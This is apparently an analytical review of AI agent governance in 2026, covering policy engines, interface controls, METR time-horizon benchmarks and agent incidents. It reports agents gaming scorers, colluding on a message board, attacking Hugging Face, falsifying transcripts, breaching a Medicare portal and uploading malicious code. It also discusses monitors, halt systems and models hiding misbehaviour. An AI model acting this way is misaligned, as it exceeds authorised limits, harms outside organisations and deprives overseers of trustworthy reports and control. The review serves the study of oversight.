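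### Does governance improve an agent's work?

*When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) tests part of this question experimentally. It draws on 321 sources to design a governance framework for teams of agents, then examines the effect of placing a comprehensive governance procedure at the start of an agent's instructions. The procedure helped only when the model had spare reasoning capacity.

The form of the instructions also mattered with the most capable models. One task was prior authorisation, in which an American health insurer or public programme decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. The researchers replaced the general procedure with a "definition of done" for each task, which set out what the finished work had to satisfy. They drew it from the policy that applied to the case and from published US standards, without using the hidden answers. The success rate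 on a single attempt rose from 40 to 68 per cent. It reached 84 per cent when the researchers combined five attempts using a method that favours the answer on which attempts agree.

This is good evidence for telling an agent precisely what a task requires, but weaker evidence for governance as IAPS uses the word. The researchers measured whether agents did the work correctly, but an agent that decides insurance cases well can still obey a hidden instruction in a patient's file. Some of the 28-point gain may come from better task instructions, which a manager would want regardless of safety. The last 16 points required several runs of the model, and about one case in six still failed.

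A procedure in a prompt also depends on the model to follow it. IMDA's version 1.5 distinguishes such prompt-layer controls from structural and rule-based ones. The experiment does not show how well structural and rule-based controls would work, and they matter most when a model is misaligned or an attacker has hijacked it.

### Rules for sequences and rules for screens

Most permissions apply to one action at a time. A firm may let its agent read customer records and send email, but not want it to read the records and then email them to a stranger. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, the conceptual paper from March 2026, therefore defines rules over an agent's execution path, the sequence of steps it takes during a task. A policy function expresses each rule, and a policy engine applies it while the agent runs. The paper treats existing approaches as special cases of this scheme. For example,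 an ordinary permission can be seen as a rule that ignores everything except the next step.

In the office chair purchase, a limit of $500 per payment would still let an agent send the fraudulent seller $4,000 in eight payments of $500. A rule over the path could add up the payments and stop the second one, or require the owner's approval before any payment to a seller the agent had found only minutes earlier.

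In IAPS's terms, such a rule is a control measure that depends on visibility, because the engine needs a record of what the agent has already done. That record may be incomplete if the agent gives part of the job to another agent or uses a service that keeps its own records. Someone also has to anticipate which sequences of actions are dangerous, and a loose rule would miss frauds that nobody had imagined. A strict rule against paying new sellers would block payments to many honest ones.

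*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) focuses on what the user sees. The paper distinguishes measures inside an agent's system, such as a monitor for hidden instructions, from measures in shared infrastructure, such as a protocol for communication between agents. It adds a third kind, measures in the interface, such as a button that interrupts the agent mid-task. The paper also collects design patterns from existing products. Some patterns display the agent's reasoning, plans and actions, and some let the user edit a plan before the agent carries it out.

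An editable plan might have saved the firm its $4,000, because the owner could have seen the step "pay new supplier by bank transfer" and deleted it or asked for escrow. Interfaces are also practical for regulators, since an inspector can check that a stop button exists and works without access to the model's internals. IAPS already counted the components through which an agent interacts with its user as part of the system layer, so the paper is best read as giving regulators a more specific place to act rather than as adding a sixth kind of outcome to the five.

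Interface rules work only if someone reads what is on the screen. Users may approve long plans without reading them, which is the automation bias that concerns IMDA. An agent that works overnight or deals mostly with other agents may finish before anyone opens the plan.

### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

A policy engine or a stop button works best when one organisation controls the whole system. The Gradient Institute's report is mainly about what happens when it does not. It divides deployments into three tiers according to the minimum governance that the interacting agents have in common:

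- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, for instance those of a marketplace, but each controls only its own agents.
- In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority, and the default attitude to an unknown agent is distrust.

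If the firm's agent buys chairs through a marketplace that requires verified sellers, the marketplace can exclude a fraudster. If the agent deals with an unknown seller's agent on the open web, the firm can check what it is told and limit what it risks, but it cannot inspect the other agent's logs or shut that agent down. The tiers add to IAPS's five kinds of measures by showing that a deployer may be able to use the same measure in one setting but not in another.

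The Gradient Institute examines how this complicates four ordinary practices. Attribution, or tracing an outcome to the agents and people who caused it, is harder when the outcome arises from many interactions and no single agent was at fault. Authorisation has to cover agents that create other agents, and a created agent's permissions should generally be a subset of its parent's. Human oversight is difficult when agents send many messages quickly, and evaluating each agent alone can miss what they do together. Copies of one agent share its flaws, so a fault can appear in thousands of places at once, unlike the mistakes of employees who think independently.

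The report describes a range of controls but does not prescribe any, and it makes no policy recommendations. Its consultations with industry suggest that much of the problem had yet to arise in mid-2026. Companies mostly used agents for internal work that people or software could check, or gave customer-facing agents narrow tasks and strict limits. Few had deliberately connected agents across different parts of their business. Consumers were less restrained, and their general-purpose agents, such as OpenClaw, had begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services without approval from any risk or compliance department.

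## How the report's expectations compare with the agents of 2026

When IAPS wrote its guide, agents usually failed at tasks that would take a skilled person more than an hour. The guide predicted that this would change, perhaps within months, and warned that governance was falling behind. Agents then improved faster than the trend it cited, at least on tests. Some of the best-documented failures of 2026 happened while AI companies were testing their own agents, a setting the guide barely covers.

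### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supplied much of the guide's evidence on performance. In August 2024 it found that agents roughly matched humans on tasks that took people about 30 minutes but completed fewer than 20 per cent of those that took an hour or more. Citing *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), the guide reported that the length of tasks agents could complete was doubling every seven months.

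This length is called a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks by how long they take people, and the agent may finish them much sooner.

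December 2026 is 20 months after the guide appeared. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(20/7), or about 7, so one hour becomes roughly seven. But Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in the same week as the guide, at about 110 minutes, and from that starting point the same growth would give 13 hours.

Agents' time horizon probably passed seven hours in February 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR put that model's horizon at about 12 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) after correcting its calculations in March. In January the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's current fit shows the horizon doubling every 129 days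 since 2023. At that rate, it grows about 26-fold in 20 months.

METR's tasks then became too easy to measure the best models. Since May it has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) obtained three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
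|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The human times are also uncertain. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for this uncertainty. The trend is better established than any one model's horizon. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

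Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a task's difficulty for agents hardly rises as the time it takes humans goes from 2 to 30 minutes, and then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The guide appeared just as agents were moving beyond 30-minute tasks, so the growth since then is more impressive than the same multiple would have been earlier.

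The figure for real work is lower. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. That task length is below seven hours and far below METR's results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 per cent success, horizons based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are shaky because Naam compares the companies' data with horizons extrapolated from other benchmark scores, which METR did not measure directly. But the direction of the gap is plausible, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

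*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

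### What a longer horizon requires

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). To succeed half the time, it has to cut its error rate to about 0.7 per cent per step, or 0.07 per cent for a 1,000-step task. Longer tasks require agents to make fewer mistakes per step or to notice and correct them.

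A 50 per cent horizon is also a poor guide to what an agent can safely do alone. Under the same assumption, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. But real errors are not independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Deployers who could tell these groups apart could safely delegate tasks much longer than ten minutes, but they would have to test the agent on their own tasks to learn which group each belongs to.

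The length of an agent's tasks matters for safety as well as usefulness. An agent that works for hours takes many actions between human checks, and one that persists after a failure may try things its user never wanted.

### Old benchmarks and forecasts

| Test | Figure in the guide | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 53%, with 71.7% reported for an agent based on o3 | 93.9% (Claude Mythos) |
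| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 12.24% for the best agent, about 72% for humans | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra, on OSWorld 2.0) |

The scores in the second row come from different versions of the test, so they do not show that agents have caught up with the humans in the guide's table. The newer score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which also reports 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version.

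IAPS compiled its figures in December 2024, but some dated from 2023. The scores of 15 per cent on GAIA, a test of everyday assistance, and 14.41 per cent on WebArena, a test of using websites, were for GPT-4 agents and came from the papers that introduced those tests. The guide presented them as evidence about "today's" agents, so it probably made the agents of the time look weaker than they were.

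The guide also cited a forecast by Pimpale and colleagues that agents would reach 90 per cent on SWE-bench, Cybench and RE-Bench by the end of 2026. The forecasters thought long delays were more likely than early success, and that RE-Bench, a test of AI research, could take up to eight years longer. Claude Mythos reached the SWE-bench threshold months before the forecast date. The RE-Bench forecast is harder to check because METR now combines the benchmark's tasks with others to calculate time horizons. Scores on Cybench, which consists of staged hacking contests, matter less now that agents have broken into real organisations.

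Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, predicted that a billion agents would be in service by the end of the company's 2026 financial year, which ended in January 2026. Whether he was right depends on what counts as an agent. One experiment at OpenAI in July launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which presumably ran for a few days at most. A billion would be easy to reach if every running copy counted, much easier than if only agents with a lasting job did.

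### Three incidents

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software while isolated from the others. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered one another and set up a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, began on 11 July, and about 700 of these agents joined it.

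The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept false results. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had not built such a check. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. An unreleased OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5 per cent, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. Hugging Face's security alarms detected the intrusion, and its staff later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. By 22 July OpenAI had acknowledged that the intruders were its own agents.

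One warning came on 26 June, when METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved and by OpenAI's willingness to share internal incidents, reasoning that a company that caught these problems would probably catch worse ones. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Either OpenAI knew this in June and detection did not lead to prevention, or its monitoring had missed something serious.

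The second incident was a few weeks earlier, in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay of about three months is more worrying than the damage, because an organisation cannot check its records, close the gap or warn the people affected until it knows about a breach.

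Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The false instruction partly excuses the models, since their job was to attack simulated targets. The excuse is weak, though, because an agent meant to work unsupervised has to notice when its instructions don't fit the facts.

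METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens more such cases across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The incidents and the five kinds of measure

| Kind | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Claude tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Failed: agents knowingly went beyond their tasks | Failed: the agent entered a system without permission | Failed: models discounted signs that the targets were real |
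| Control | Did not stop the attack before it reached an outside company | Did not prevent the breach | Did not keep the models away from real targets |
| Visibility | Detailed records existed, but did not lead to timely intervention | Missing for the government until September | Records allowed Anthropic to assess the behaviour afterwards |
| Security and robustness | Isolation between agents failed | The portal's defences failed | The test environment was wrongly configured |
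| Societal integration | No settled rule on who pays; California sued later | No prompt notification; Australia planned rules later | Anthropic published its own assessment |

Visibility had the most mixed results. Outsiders could hardly have explained the Hugging Face attack without the agents' transcripts, which included their reasoning. Yet the agents tried to tamper with those transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the ones they examined. An activity log is less useful if the agent can alter it, a problem that the guide's short account of logging does not mention. A log can also prevent harm only if a person or trusted software reads it in time to act.

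The guide anticipated much of the behaviour. It warned that agents might exploit loopholes to earn rewards and might evade safety mechanisms to reach a goal. Its control category includes procedures for using agents that may be deceptive, and it assigns safety testing to developers. It did not anticipate that the tests themselves could harm outsiders. It recommends sandboxes as a safe place to test agents, and its fictional examples all involve agents already in use, such as a financial adviser, a content moderator and an advertising agent. Even Zer0, the fictional agent that finds software flaws, becomes dangerous only through the people who gain access to it. In July, agents with similar skills attacked a company before anyone had to decide who should have access to them.

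OpenAI was the deployer as well as the developer, so the guide's advice to deployers on payment limits, time-outs and similar tools already applied. But the guide gave too little weight to agents being tested inside a laboratory. A deployer who buys an agent can usually refuse to use it until someone has tested it, whereas a laboratory has to run untested models to learn what they can do. It also gives them hard problems, sometimes removes safeguards to measure their full abilities, and runs thousands of copies at once. The guide's emphasis on service providers held up better, since Hugging Face, an outside service, raised the alarm.

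### What the responses would have to show

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) that OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning on 18 August. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. Models need a review before staff can use them and another before release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

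Thirty-five seconds is short compared with the events of July. At the average rate, the agents would have sent five or six messages in that time and taken one or two of the actions that Hugging Face recorded. The attack lasted days, so the slow part was noticing it and deciding to act. To show that the halt system works, OpenAI would have to stage unannounced escapes and publish both how long it took to order a halt after an agent's first forbidden action and how long the agent took to stop after the order. The drills should include sub-agents and any programs an agent has already started on other machines, because stopping a model's output does not necessarily stop those.

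The pauses are harder to judge, because a pause prevents incidents while it lasts but is evidence of lasting improvement only if serious incidents become rarer afterwards for the same amount of agent activity. The September escape came about a month after OpenAI announced the August pause, which is not encouraging, although that pause covered only part of its training. In the containment tests, a model might find a weakness and not report it. OpenAI could check for this by planting known weaknesses and counting how many its models report.

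Researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI has also tried to change how its models behave. It built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

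That is a large improvement on the behaviour that caused the trouble, but a score of zero does not rule out rare failures. A model that passes 300 independent trials could still fail about 1 per cent of the time, which would mean 200 agents out of 20,000. OpenAI also wrote the test for its own model. In June METR had warned that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could be a reason for more concern, because models might have learned to avoid detection. Stronger evidence would come from tests that outsiders design and OpenAI has not seen, together with records from ordinary use, where the model has no reason to suspect a test.

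California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). IAPS expected liability law to struggle with foreseeability, among other issues. The message boards that began in May and METR's June report may make foreseeability easier to prove here than in most cases. A judgment against OpenAI would show that a court can assign responsibility for what hundreds of agents did together. To show that liability prevents harm, the state would also need evidence that laboratories spent more on containment, or delayed risky tests, because they expected to pay damages. A settlement without findings of fact would not establish either point.

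Australia's planned rules should have a simpler test, given what went wrong there. If they require developers to report breaches, victims should learn of an incident within days instead of three months, even when the developer is abroad. Reports might increase at first, which could be a good sign, since companies may be disclosing cases they would once have kept to themselves.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. The Hugging Face inquiry was an early trial of this idea. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, so many that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they examined and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal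 important to their conclusions. Their remit did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. An inquiry into whether a measure works would need access to evidence of its effectiveness and the right to publish what it finds.
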